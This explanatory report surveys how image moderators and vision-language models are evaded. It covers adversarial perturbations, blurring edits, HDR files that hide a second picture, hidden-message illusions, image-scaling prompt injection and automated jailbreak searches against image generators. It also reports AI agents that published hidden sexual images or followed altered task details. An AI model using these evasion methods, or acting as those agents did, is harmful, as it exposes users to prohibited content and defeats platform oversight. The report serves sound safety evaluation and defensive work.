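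The exceptions were models closely related to the one attacked. In one test, the researchers built four models from identical starting components and trained them on overlapping data. They attacked one model and scored the other three on how harmful and helpful their answers were. The scores rose from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. A model trained for three passes through the data instead of one scored about 40 percent, not much above its normal 30 percent. But an image calculated for eight close relatives of a target also worked almost perfectly on the target. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that transfer is impossible.

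Two of the same researchers and new colleagues later proposed an explanation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between changing a model's input and changing its internal representation of that input. Two networks can give identical answers while storing information differently. Suppose one network represents a picture by two numbers and uses the first as its violence score, while another stores the same numbers in the opposite order and uses the second. Both give every picture the same score. Adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first network's score by 1 but doesn't change the second network's score.

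Real representations have far more than two numbers, which makes accidental agreement less likely. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, with *H* numbers in each, only about √(2/(π*H*)) of an internal change's effect transfers on average. With 4,096 numbers, this is about 1.2 percent, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one. A change to the input would transfer completely, because the two networks respond identically to every input.

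In the VLMs that Gupta and colleagues studied, a component called a projector converts the image encoder's output into a form that the language model can use. After this step, no two of the models they compared represented images in a similar way. An image jailbreak therefore behaves like an internal change that suits only one model, even though the image enters as pixels, like ordinary input. The jailbreaks did transfer when the researchers altered the representation after the projector. Text jailbreaks also transferred between models of this type, although success on individual models ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

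This probably explains why misreading differs from jailbreaking. To make a model identify an image as a cake, an alteration only has to produce an embedding close to the encoder's normal one for a cake. Each model's projector has already learned to pass on "cake" correctly, so differences between projectors don't prevent the misreading. A jailbreak needs the projector to pass on a signal that no ordinary picture would produce. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this comparison on VLMs. They also note that their study covers only VLMs with a separate projector, and that real networks differ in more ways than a rotation.

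The 2024 finding has also weakened a little. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that newer image jailbreaks succeeded on average 17 to 35 percent of the time against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three closed models that were fairly old by then. An earlier method succeeded 6 to 12 percent of the time in the same tests.

Platforms that adapt a publicly available model into a moderator have the most reason to worry about both kinds of attack. Gupta and colleagues tested language models without vision and found that internal attacks transferred consistently between versions adapted from the same original. The internal representations of these versions had a similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Some further training on the platform's own examples may therefore leave the original model's weaknesses largely in place.

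### Ordinary edits

Ordinary image edits that require no knowledge of a filter can make it fail. In *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to three commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They used seven such edits, including blurring, added noise and colour changes.

They first submitted the original images and kept only those the service flagged as unsafe. They then edited these images and calculated the share that the service now classified as safe. This measures how stable a verdict is, separately from whether the original verdict was right.

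All three services changed some of their verdicts when a sample of 1,000 pornographic images was edited. Edits with a fixed effect, such as a change of colour, reversed between 1 and 44 percent of verdicts. Other edits have an adjustable strength and will destroy any picture if they are strong enough, so the researchers also measured how much of the image's structure survived, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. When edited images had to score at least 0.6, one of the adjustable edits reversed 30 to 46 percent of verdicts, depending on the service.

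These percentages leave out the unedited images that the services had already failed to flag, which ranged from 1.5 to 8.8 percent depending on the service. One service missed 88 of the 1,000 images and flagged 912. A fixed edit that reversed 8.1 percent of those 912 verdicts would let through another 74. If the service still missed the original 88, a total of 162 would pass, or about 16 percent of the sample, so a platform that looked only at the 8.1 percent would underestimate its exposure by half.

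Alecci and colleagues tested their larger datasets only on OpenAI's service, because it is free to use. The fixed edits reversed 16 to 35 percent of unsafe verdicts on a collection of sexual, violent and self-harm images, 14 to 21 percent on a collection of memes, and 1 to 8 percent on the pornographic images. A platform that tested only pornography would therefore overestimate how well the service resists these edits. Self-harm images were consistently the easiest to get past the filter, and violent images were the hardest at most levels of similarity.

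The researchers also gradually increased the strength of the adjustable edits. Of the pornographic images that OpenAI's service had flagged, between 86 and 100 percent passed as safe at some strength in the tested range. This part of the study set no minimum for similarity to the original, so some of the pictures may have been too damaged to be worth posting. Still, an uploader who can keep trying stronger versions has a good chance of finding one that passes.

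Comparisons between the services need some caution. OpenAI's service returns a yes or no, but Amazon's returns labels and Google's returns likelihoods, so the researchers had to choose what counted as unsafe for the other two. They counted an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any label or if Google rated a category as at least "likely". A platform with different cut-offs would get different figures. The results also don't show how well ChatGPT's own safety reasoning model would handle the same edits.

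Ordinary edits were generally less effective than the calculated alterations, as expected from the linear scorer, because most of the pixel changes they make aren't aimed at the filter's weights. They are also much more common, since people blur, recolour and degrade pictures every day for innocent reasons. Some prohibited images will therefore get past these services even when nobody is trying to evade them.

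## Files and pictures that show the checker one thing and the viewer another

A checker can miss what people see in an image even without an adversarial perturbation, a calculated change that makes a model misread the pixels it receives. This happens in two ways. Some image files can produce two different pictures, and the checker reads only one. Other images give everyone the same pixels, but people recognise a hidden word or scene that the model overlooks. The first method exploits the software that opens the image and the second exploits weaknesses in the model's vision, so fixing one problem does not fix the other.

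### Photographs with two renditions

High-dynamic-range (HDR) photographs keep more detail in very bright and very dark areas than ordinary ones. Many screens can't display the extra range, so the same photograph may look different on different devices. Adobe describes a solution in which a single file holds both a standard and an HDR rendition, and the screen's capabilities determine what people see. Normally both renditions show the same scene.

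The HDR gain map format doesn't require the standard and HDR versions of an image to match. Greg Benz Photography's *Cats vs dogs (HDR gain map test)* is a harmless demonstration in which one file shows a cat on standard screens and a dog on HDR screens. A filter that reads only the standard version will detect a cat even when the user sees a dog.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether moderation systems detect files whose HDR rendition breaks a platform's rules. The researchers selected 100 sexual images that six commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, all flagged in plain form. Nine VLMs, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also recognised all 100. When the researchers put each image in a file as the HDR rendition, with a harmless standard rendition, none of the 15 systems detected any of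 them.

A score of 0 out of 100 is closer to one failure repeated 100 times than to 100 separate failures. The researchers tested two kinds of file and, within each kind, used the same harmless picture as the standard rendition of every file, so each system was in effect judging one picture again and again. The test shows that none of the 15 systems took the HDR rendition into account, but a handful of files would have been enough to show that. The sexual content wasn't hard to recognise, since the same systems recognised it every time they received it.

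Viewers may not notice anything odd. Ten people with HDR-capable devices compared 20 reconstructed pictures with the originals, and none reported a difference. But all ten noticed strange transitions in files made with a different setting, so some of these files will look suspicious.

### Five agents asked to use only suitable images

Shen and colleagues also tested five AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The user asked the agent to do a task such as preparing a newsletter or updating a product catalogue, using only images suitable for a general audience. The images supplied were harmless in the standard rendition and sexual in the HDR rendition. Each agent faced 120 such cases, and the researchers checked that the published file still contained both renditions.

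OpenAI's Codex, Z.ai's ZCode and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code published the harmful images in all 120 cases, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so in 118. In the other two, Claude Code looked inside the files because they were unusually large, and found the hidden content. Claude Code, ZCode and Kimi Code all rechecked image details, but they generally looked at the standard rendition again, so rechecking could only confirm their first answer.

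DeepSeek Harness published harmful images in only 38 of 120 cases (32 percent). It repeatedly reconsidered whether the images were suitable and inspected their metadata, the technical information stored in the file with the picture. These checks made its runs longer, averaging 7.8 minutes and 42 tool calls, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 minutes and 8 to 11 calls for the other four agents.

DeepSeek Harness ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the nine VLMs that had missed all 100 images, so it wasn't better at recognising sexual content. But as an agent, the model could open the file and investigate. The study doesn't report how often DeepSeek Harness would have rejected genuine HDR photographs, so its caution may have drawbacks beyond the extra time.

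In a second set of 120 cases per agent, the researchers used the same mismatch to mislead the agent about its task. The user saw correct details in the HDR rendition, such as the address a document should be sent to, while the agent read altered details in the standard rendition. The attack succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the agent. DeepSeek Harness resisted six of these attacks, spending an average of almost 24 minutes on each.

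### When the two-rendition attack works

The attacker needs no access to the model, but the file has to keep both renditions until it reaches the viewer, and the viewer needs a screen and software that can display HDR. Everyone else sees the harmless picture. A platform can prevent the attack by converting every upload to a standard image, but this loses the HDR quality. A platform that wants to keep HDR has to check both renditions and compare them. Shen and colleagues expect the attack to become more practical as HDR support spreads. Instagram and Threads already support HDR photographs.

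An assistant that edits a two-rendition file will probably spoil the attack, because if it receives only the standard rendition, it will produce an edited version of the harmless picture. The danger is greater when an assistant approves, forwards or publishes the original file, as the five agents did.

Human review can catch adversarially altered pictures but may fail here. A moderator with a standard screen would see only the harmless picture and might dismiss an accurate complaint from a user with a newer phone.

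Shen and colleagues reported the weakness to moderation services, social media platforms, phone makers and the maintainers of open-source software. One major social media platform, which they don't name, confirmed it, rated it high severity and paid them a reward. The other reports were still under review when the paper came out in November 2026.

### Earlier mismatches

HDR is the latest feature to let one file show different things to software and to people. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the part of an image file that controls transparency. According to the University of Texas at San Antonio, where the research took place, image recognition systems frequently overlooked this information (UTSA, 2024). They could therefore process a different picture from the one on the user's screen.

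Shen and colleagues tried the transparency attack on their own 100 images. Eight of the nine VLMs detected the sexual content, but five of the six moderation services still missed it. VLM developers have presumably improved how their software handles transparency, but a platform that relies on a separate moderation service may remain exposed to the attack, which has been public since 2024.

An image can also give the model something people don't see. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) explains that AI products often shrink large images before passing them to the model, and that the smaller image can contain instructions that are invisible at full size. The security company used such images to extract users' data from several products, including Google's Gemini CLI.

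The visible page of a PDF can also differ from the text that software extracts. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) attributes this difference to gaps that the PDF specification permits or that programs tolerate, rather than to a bug in any one program, so a single software update is unlikely to fix it.

### Messages hidden in ordinary pixels

Some pictures look like a street or a forest at first glance but reveal a word when the viewer steps back. The file contains only one image, which both the model and the viewer receive. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,571 AI-generated pictures that hid slurs or hate symbols in harmless scenes. Annotators saw the message immediately in 1,031 of them and needed help, such as a blurred or smaller version, to see it in the other 540.

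The best of six moderation classifiers detected 20.9 percent of the pictures with hidden slurs and 24.5 percent of those with hidden symbols. None of the nine vision-language models detected more than 10.2 percent of either kind. This table compares how well four of the systems detected plain and hidden messages.

| System | Slurs, plain | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, plain | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
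| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |
| Q16, an open-source classifier | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

GPT-4o recognised every plain message but almost none of the hidden ones, which is the clearest evidence that hiding the messages caused the failures. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flagged even the plain messages, so its low score on the hidden ones is weak evidence about the effect of hiding.

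Telling the VLMs to look for an illusion made little difference. They also missed hidden digits, which they would have no safety reason to avoid naming. The best model identified only 9.5 percent of the digits.

Qu and colleagues traced the failure to the vision encoder. They found that pictures with the same surface scene had similar embeddings regardless of the message hidden in them, so a ruined building with a hidden symbol is encoded much like one without it. One likely reason is that developers train these encoders on captioned pictures, and captions usually describe the most obvious content.

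Simple image processing can make the hidden message easier to detect. When researchers blurred the fine detail and increased the contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3 to 70 percent. But that rate counts only hateful pictures, so a filter that also flagged every harmless picture could score 100 percent.

Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, included pictures with hidden digits, which a filter should pass. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Applying one fixed kind of processing to every picture achieved at best about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their own system examines seven versions of each picture and learns which to rely on. It caught 95.9 percent of the hateful pictures and passed 90.6 percent of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 93 percent.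 However, it matches pictures against a library of known slurs and symbols, and it performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of symbol.

Most of this research concerns words and symbols, but models also miss hidden objects. The models tested in *SemVink* (2025) recognised at most 5.4 percent of hidden words and objects in pictures at normal size. Simple violent or sexual shapes would probably get past a filter too. A detailed photograph would be harder to hide because these illusions depend on coarse patterns.

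Thoughtworks' *Seeing beyond the pixels* reports that when someone uploads a picture with harmful text hidden in it to an image generator, the new version often keeps the text and can carry the generator's own "safe generation" tag. The technology consultancy tested 34 moderation tools against hidden text and found that all of them fell short.

### Failing to read and failing to judge

A model that fails to flag a hidden threat may not have read the words, or it may have read them and classified them as harmless. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SmuggleBench, a benchmark built to distinguish these failures. It contains 1,700 pictures with harmful text that people can read. In 1,400, the text is hard for a model to make out, for example because it is tiny, faint, handwritten or part of an illusion. In the other 300, the text is easier to read, but its surroundings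 disguise the meaning, as when a harmful phrase sits in a long passage about something else.

The researchers asked each model to write down any text it found and then label the picture safe or unsafe. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The table gives averages across the ways of hiding text and includes only the largest Qwen model.

| Model | Hard to read: text read | Hard to read: labelled safe | Disguised meaning: text read | Disguised meaning: labelled safe |
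|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 98.5% | 45.1% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.6% | 84.9% | 64.2% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 16.8% | 90.4% | 59.9% | 90.3% |

The results were most extreme for illusions, where GPT-5 read the text in 0.3 percent of the pictures and labelled 99.5 percent safe. Gemini did best on handwriting but still labelled 61 percent of those pictures safe.

The figures also give a minimum for how often a model read the text and passed the picture anyway. Among the pictures with disguised meaning, Gemini labelled 83.7 percent safe and failed to read the text in 35.8 percent. Even if it passed every picture whose text it failed to read, that leaves 47.9 percent where it read the harmful text and still labelled the picture safe. The same calculation gives a minimum of 43.8 percent for GPT-5.

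GPT-5 seems to have had trouble judging the hard-to-read text as well as reading it, so better reading alone wouldn't have fixed the problem. It read 9.9 percent of those texts but labelled only 1.5 percent of the pictures unsafe, so it must have passed most of the pictures whose text it had read.

These calculations depend on a loose definition of reading. Li and colleagues counted a text as read if all its characters appeared somewhere in the model's answer, which can happen by chance in a long answer. They also don't report a control test using the same messages in plain type, so GPT-5 might have passed some of them regardless of how they were displayed.

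The researchers ran a tenth of the benchmark on more than two dozen models, and every model labelled at least 82 percent of the pictures as safe. Versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering did 3 to 8 percentage points worse than the ordinary versions. The newest models tested, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, so current models may do better.

### What a better model would change

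A more capable or better-aligned model can't judge a rendition it never receives. All nine VLMs in the HDR test correctly described the standard rendition as harmless, so more refusal training wouldn't help. A more capable model helps only if it can open the file and look for a second picture, as DeepSeek Harness did. Having the platform's own software extract both renditions before any model judges them presumably takes less compute.

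When a model misses a hidden message, it usually has the information but uses it poorly, so a better model can help. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) studied mistakes that VLMs corrected after a closer look at part of an image. In 47 to 73 percent of these cases, enlarging pixels that the model had already received was enough. *SMSP* (2026) attributes failures on hidden characters to a bias towards fine detail, and found that viewing pictures at several scales helped every model it tested.

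The vision encoder has to improve, though. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 12 VLMs on images in which the arrangement of a scene forms words. Four people who knew to look for hidden words read 95.75 percent of them, while no model read more than 2.1 percent. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL read 0.5 percent, and the 72-billion-parameter version read 0.6 percent. The two have similar vision encoders, and most of the extra parameters are in the language model. When the researchers trained only the smaller version's encoder on examples, that model's score rose to 89 percent.

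Training on SmuggleBench gave a more ambiguous result. Li, Ma and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on half of the pictures and tested it on the other half. The share of harmful pictures that it labelled safe fell from 95 to 13.5 percent, but the share of texts that it could read rose by only 10 points, to 35 percent. The researchers infer that the model had mainly learned to recognise the style of such pictures. It also wrongly flagged 8.2 percent of harmless pictures collected from the web, up from 1.6 percent. A model that reacts to style might flag a much larger share of the harmless illusions that people make as art.

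Thoughtworks also found that the models it trained on hidden text averaged only 63 to 75 percent accuracy, compared with about 90 percent for its own system, which processes the picture to reveal the text before a VLM reads it.

Once a model has read the words, better alignment could help by training it to treat concealment as a warning sign. With a similar aim, Li, Ma and colleagues prompted the largest Qwen3-VL model to reason more carefully. The share of harmful pictures it labelled safe fell from 90.4 to 83.2 percent, while false alarms on harmless pictures rose from 1.5 to 4.2 percent. The model read almost none of the text in illusions and still labelled 99 percent of them safe.

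## Requests the model reads correctly and still accepts

A vision-language model can describe an upload accurately, interpret the accompanying text correctly and still help produce a picture that the platform prohibits. Better perception would reduce misreadings of altered images, but it can't prevent these failures, which lie in the decision about the request, the image generator's choices or the rule itself.

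### Harm in the combination of picture and text

Two photographs and two captions can be combined into four posts about a group of immigrants. One photograph shows families living beside a landfill, and the other shows families at a graduation ceremony. The captions are "They deserve this" and "They don't deserve this". The post is hateful if the landfill has the first caption or the graduation has the second, and sympathetic in the other two cases.

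A filter that scores the photograph and the caption separately and then adds the scores can't classify all four posts correctly. It blocks both hateful posts only if each post's total is above the threshold, so the scores of the two photographs and two captions must add up to more than twice the threshold. The sympathetic posts use the same photographs and captions in the opposite pairings, so to pass both, the filter needs those same four scores to add up to less than twice the threshold. Both conditions can't hold, so the filter has to process the photograph and the caption together.

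For *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook built a test that included harmless memes sharing a picture or a caption with a hateful one, so that a model couldn't do well by looking at only the picture or only the caption. The best model they tried classified 64.7 percent of the memes correctly, compared with 84.7 percent for people. Current models are much better at relating words to pictures.

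A platform can still miss the problem if it tests its text filter only on text and its image filter only on images. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) cites fragmented testing, often limited to one kind of input, as one reason it is hard to tell whether safety has kept up with capability. The report evaluates seven models under a single protocol that covers language, vision-language and image generation tasks.

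An edit can also create the harmful combination. A film-maker might well ask for smoke and broken glass in a photo of a railway station, but the finished picture could pass for a news photo of a bombing.

### Rules that depend on facts outside the picture

Some rules depend on facts that are in neither the picture nor the request, such as whether the person shown has consented or what the user intends to do with the result. For example, either a film-maker or a fraudster could ask the model to make the boxer's cut look worse.

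Suppose 1,000 people send that photograph with the same request, and 10 of them plan a fraud. The model receives identical inputs, so it has no basis for treating the senders differently. It can accept every request and help all 10, or refuse every request and turn away 990 people with a legitimate purpose. Asking users why they want the edit adds little, because the 10 can give the same answer as the 990. More training might move the model from one policy to the other, but it can't separate the two groups.

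A tester who sees the model accept such a request therefore needs to check the platform's rule before recording a failure. If the rule allows realistic injuries in fiction, the model may have applied it correctly to a user who lied. In that case, the problem is a weakness in the platform's policy, or a risk the platform has accepted, and it needs a different response than if the model had ignored a clear prohibition.

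### Requests that never name the subject

A request can also leave the subject of a picture open, and the generator may then fill in a prohibited one. The prompt contains nothing prohibited, so only a check of the finished picture can catch the violation.

Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), relaying a June BBC report, describes a serious case of this in ChatGPT. Mindgard, a British AI security firm, slightly changed a popular prompt for funny pictures. The changed version specified no subject, yet ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, produced gory and sexualised scenes.

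According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, ChatGPT titled one picture of a young woman covered in blood "Grim crime scene aftermath". Another picture showed a frightened woman tied up and gagged, and its title mentioned fear and restraint. Some part of the system had evidently represented these scenes accurately, but the pictures still reached the user.

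Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. Mindgard said OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but small changes to the wording got past the block. After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI took further action and said that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and that it combines automated systems with human review. The researchers found that further small changes still worked.

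One would expect this from a fix aimed at the wording. The words were harmless to begin with, so a filter that detects one version has no general basis for blocking the next. The generator still tends to draw such scenes, and the output check still has whatever gap let them through.

Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, attributes the pictures to OpenAI's training data. That is plausible, since a generator can only draw on what it has learned, but it doesn't explain why this request led to violence when most vague requests don't. The conversational model may have written a violent description and passed it to the image generator. Checking this would require access to OpenAI's logs.

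The same method worked on Grok. Mindgard (2026) says it discovered this on June 11 and notified the company the next day, again receiving an automated response. In Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the researchers say the prompt still worked in July, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually produce a prohibited picture.

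That disagreement matters because the press accounts of both findings describe individual pictures and give no success rate. They show that the failure can happen, but not whether it happens once in five attempts or once in 500. The pictures also may not all have broken a rule. OpenAI's ban on sexual violence would cover some of the scenes, but another showed a man with a severe head injury, which a platform might allow in a crime drama.

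Mindgard had already reported a different weakness in January, involving sexualised images of fictitious and real people (*OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fixed that one too, but the researchers told the BBC they had found another way to get the same result.

### An automated search for what gets through

Measuring a success rate requires many attempts and a consistent definition of success. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that provides both for text-to-image generators. All four authors work at White Circle, an AI security company.

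People write a definition of the violation and three to five one-sentence scenarios. A publicly available language model with its refusal training removed writes general strategies for getting violating pictures past the safeguards, then turns each strategy into many prompts. The system sends each prompt to the image generator three times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each picture from 0 to 1 on how well it matches the definition, and the system uses the scores to revise the more successful strategies.

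This search stage makes up to 2,500 calls to the image generator. The researchers then keep the best five strategies unchanged and use another 1,500 calls on prompts written with them. Each prompt takes three calls, so the second stage tests at most 500 prompts. The researchers have not released the strategies or the final prompts.

On the researchers' own test system, the full method, which searches for strategies, succeeded with 3.67 percent of prompts, while a version that revised individual prompts directly succeeded with 0.9 percent. This may help explain why OpenAI's first fix for the Mindgard prompt didn't last. Blocking one prompt leaves the strategy behind it intact, and an attacker can use that strategy to write others.

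The main tests concerned female nudity, which all the services prohibit. A prompt counted as successful if at least one of its three pictures broke the rule. The table compares the success rate according to the automated judge, which counted any score of 0.7 or higher as a violation, with the rate based on violations that people confirmed.

| Image generator | Search stage: judge | Search stage: people | Best strategies: judge | Best strategies: people |
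|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% | 40.1% | not tested | not tested |

With the best strategies, people confirmed only 55 to 65 percent of the successes the judge had counted, partly because the search rewards whatever scores well. Over thousands of attempts, it will find both pictures that violate the rule and harmless pictures that the judge mistakes for violations.

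Older studies used much weaker judges. Kharlapenko and colleagues had people label 189 pictures from DALL·E 3, of which 53 were explicit violations. NudeNet, a common nudity detector, found about 4 of the 53. The model InternVL2 found about 42, but roughly two thirds of the pictures it flagged were not violations. When the researchers reran one earlier attack on DALL·E 3, the attack's own detector counted 17 of 33 prompts as successes, while Gemini found only 3 violating pictures in 990 attempts.

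The confirmed rates could still be a little low. In the sample of 189 pictures, Gemini missed about 30 percent of the explicit violations. From the description of the procedure, it appears that people checked only the pictures Gemini had flagged, so they would not have seen the violations it missed.

The success rate per prompt can also be higher than the rate per picture. If 13.33 percent of prompts succeed and every prompt returns three pictures, the share of violating pictures is between 4.4 percent, if each successful prompt yields one, and 13.33 percent, if each yields three.

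The study's 13 percent figure is for DALL·E 3, a 2023 model that the researchers accessed through the programming interface, although the headline of Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributes it to ChatGPT. The rate for GPT-Image-2, the much newer OpenAI model in the main tests, was about a quarter of that. Neither test involved the ChatGPT app, where a conversational model also has to accept the request.

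### Why violence is harder to score than nudity

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested graphic violence, self-injury, hate and suicide, where even people often disagreed about what counted as a violation. These people sorted each picture into one of three groups: no violation or a weak one, a borderline case, or an explicit violation. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate.

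The paper's example is a red liquid that could be blood, among objects that suggest something harmless. Two careful people can see the same things in that picture and still label it differently. The annotators also had no detailed rubric, so a platform with a precise policy on gore might get more agreement.

Gemini classified 54.9 percent of the violence prompts for Nano Banana 2 as successful. People who labelled a sample of the pictures agreed with only 38 percent of Gemini's violence flags, so the researchers multiplied the two figures and reported an adjusted rate of 20.9 percent. The same calculation reduced GPT-Image-2's rate from 38.1 to 19.1 percent.

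The adjustment is rough and may make the rates too low, because it applies a figure for single pictures to a rate for prompts, which can have more than one flagged picture. If a prompt had two flagged pictures and each flag had an independent 50 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 75 percent.

Even so, GPT-Image-2's adjusted rate for violence is almost six times its confirmed rate for nudity. OpenAI's safeguards may be weaker against violence, or the company may allow some of the pictures that the researchers counted, since rules on violence usually make exceptions for fiction, history and news. To measure its own exposure, a platform would have to score the pictures against its own rules.

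### Newer models that failed more often

OpenAI and Google released new image models after the original tests, and White Circle tested those too. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, the attack succeeded with 20.7 percent of prompts on Google's Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5 percent on Nano Banana 2. The rate was 7.8 percent on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, up from 3.3 percent on GPT-Image-2.

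Both rates more than doubled, probably not by chance. If the newer OpenAI model was also tested on about 500 prompts, the rates correspond to roughly 16 and 39 successes. Prompts from the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is smaller than 500. But three runs of the search on the researchers' own test system gave similar results, averaging 4.75 percent with a standard deviation of 0.41 points.

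White Circle suggests two explanations, but Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that neither is proven. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, including ones that lead to prohibited pictures. Or the companies may have put more effort into capability than into safeguards.

The first explanation fits how the attack works. A prompt that avoids naming its subject succeeds only if the generator infers what the writer wants, and a weaker generator may draw something else. Ordinary users would appreciate a generator that is better at this, but it would also raise the failure rate even if the filters stayed the same.

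The filters also changed. OpenAI says the safeguards for Images 2.5 build on those for 2.0, with additions to address the new risks of more capable models. The additions may have been too small to offset the better generator, or a change to the filters may have introduced a weakness. The results also depend on how White Circle ran the newer tests. The RISE paper mentions that strategies found on one generator can serve as a starting point for another, so an attacker might begin with an advantage against a later model.

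The 7.8 percent for Flare is compatible with the 1 to 1.5 percent from OpenAI's own adversarial tests, because White Circle's system kept adapting to the generator, tested only nudity and gave each prompt three chances. Neither figure predicts how often an ordinary user will see such a picture. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and these results may not apply to it.

White Circle has a commercial interest in the findings. Its founder, Denis Shilov, told Ars Technica that the laboratories evaluate their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards, and he wants governments to require independent testing, as Infobae reports. Such a requirement could bring a security company more business. His criticism also applies to the RISE study, whose authors built the attack, wrote the definitions and labelled the pictures themselves.

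There are still reasons to take the results seriously. The researchers checked their main figures by hand, which cut DALL·E 3's rate with the best strategies nearly in half, and they plan to release the code so others can repeat the tests. OpenAI and Google did not respond to Ars Technica's questions about the results.

### Copyrighted characters and artworks

A person or a filter must know the original to recognise a copy, whereas nudity is usually recognisable from the picture alone. A platform can't collect every protected drawing, photograph and film frame, and new ones appear every day. In practice it can check for famous characters and works whose owners have supplied copies, but an illustrator with a few hundred followers gets little protection.

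Having the original doesn't settle the question either. A perceptual hash will match a resized copy of a poster but not a new drawing of the character on it. An embedding works better for a new drawing, but it measures how similar the content of two images is, not whether one was copied from the other. The two photographs of the same boxing match had embeddings only 0.14 apart, but two ringside photographers could have taken them independently, and each would own the copyright in their own picture.

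Copyright protects the particular way an artist has expressed an idea but not the idea itself, a distinction that no distance between embeddings can represent. Anyone may draw a friendly robot, but one that shares enough distinctive features with a studio's character may infringe. US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", and judges and juries disagree about that at least as much as annotators do about blood.

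Filtering characters' names out of prompts doesn't reliably stop a generator from drawing them. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues prompted image and video generators with descriptions of well-known characters that left out their names. The generators often drew the characters anyway, sometimes from just two general keywords. They do this because some characters dominate the pictures associated with certain words. A user may therefore receive a protected character without asking for one, much as Mindgard's prompt produced violence without mentioning it.

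The researchers also tested defences. Having a language model rewrite the prompt first, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3, was not enough by itself, but it worked better when combined with an instruction listing what the generator should leave out. The generators in that study are now several versions old, so its results help explain the problem but are weak evidence of current failure rates.

Permission is even harder to determine, because the image doesn't show it. A picture of a cartoon mouse is lawful if the studio's marketing department or a company with a licence uploads it, and it may be lawful as part of a parody. The date also matters, because the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse entered the public domain in the United States in January 2024, while copyright still protects later versions. A model could identify the character correctly and still be unable to determine whether the user may edit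 it.

*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, found that even the best commercial vision-language models often failed to respect protected text when the picture included a copyright notice. The study used 50,000 pairs of a question and a picture of protected text, such as a book excerpt, a news article or song lyrics, some with a notice and some without. It concerns reproducing text, so it doesn't show how the same models treat a request to edit a protected drawing.

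Making the model follow copyright notices more reliably would help only a little. Copyright doesn't depend on a notice in most countries, so a picture without one may still be protected, and anyone can crop out a notice or add a false one. A model that refused every picture with a notice would also turn away the copyright owners, who are the people most likely to upload pictures with the notice intact.

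Film studios have gone to court over who is responsible. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in California in June 2025, alleging that it reproduced characters from their films. Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney that September, and in the same month all three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. At the end of 2025, no court had decided the central claims in any of these cases.

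Disney and Universal argued that Midjourney already had technical measures against violence and nudity and could have used similar ones for their characters. That argument is reasonable for such recognisable characters, because a filter would have plenty of reference pictures of them, but it is much weaker for the millions of works for which no filter has reference pictures. Warner Bros. Discovery also alleged that general prompts produced its characters without naming any of them, a behaviour that He and colleagues had measured a year earlier.

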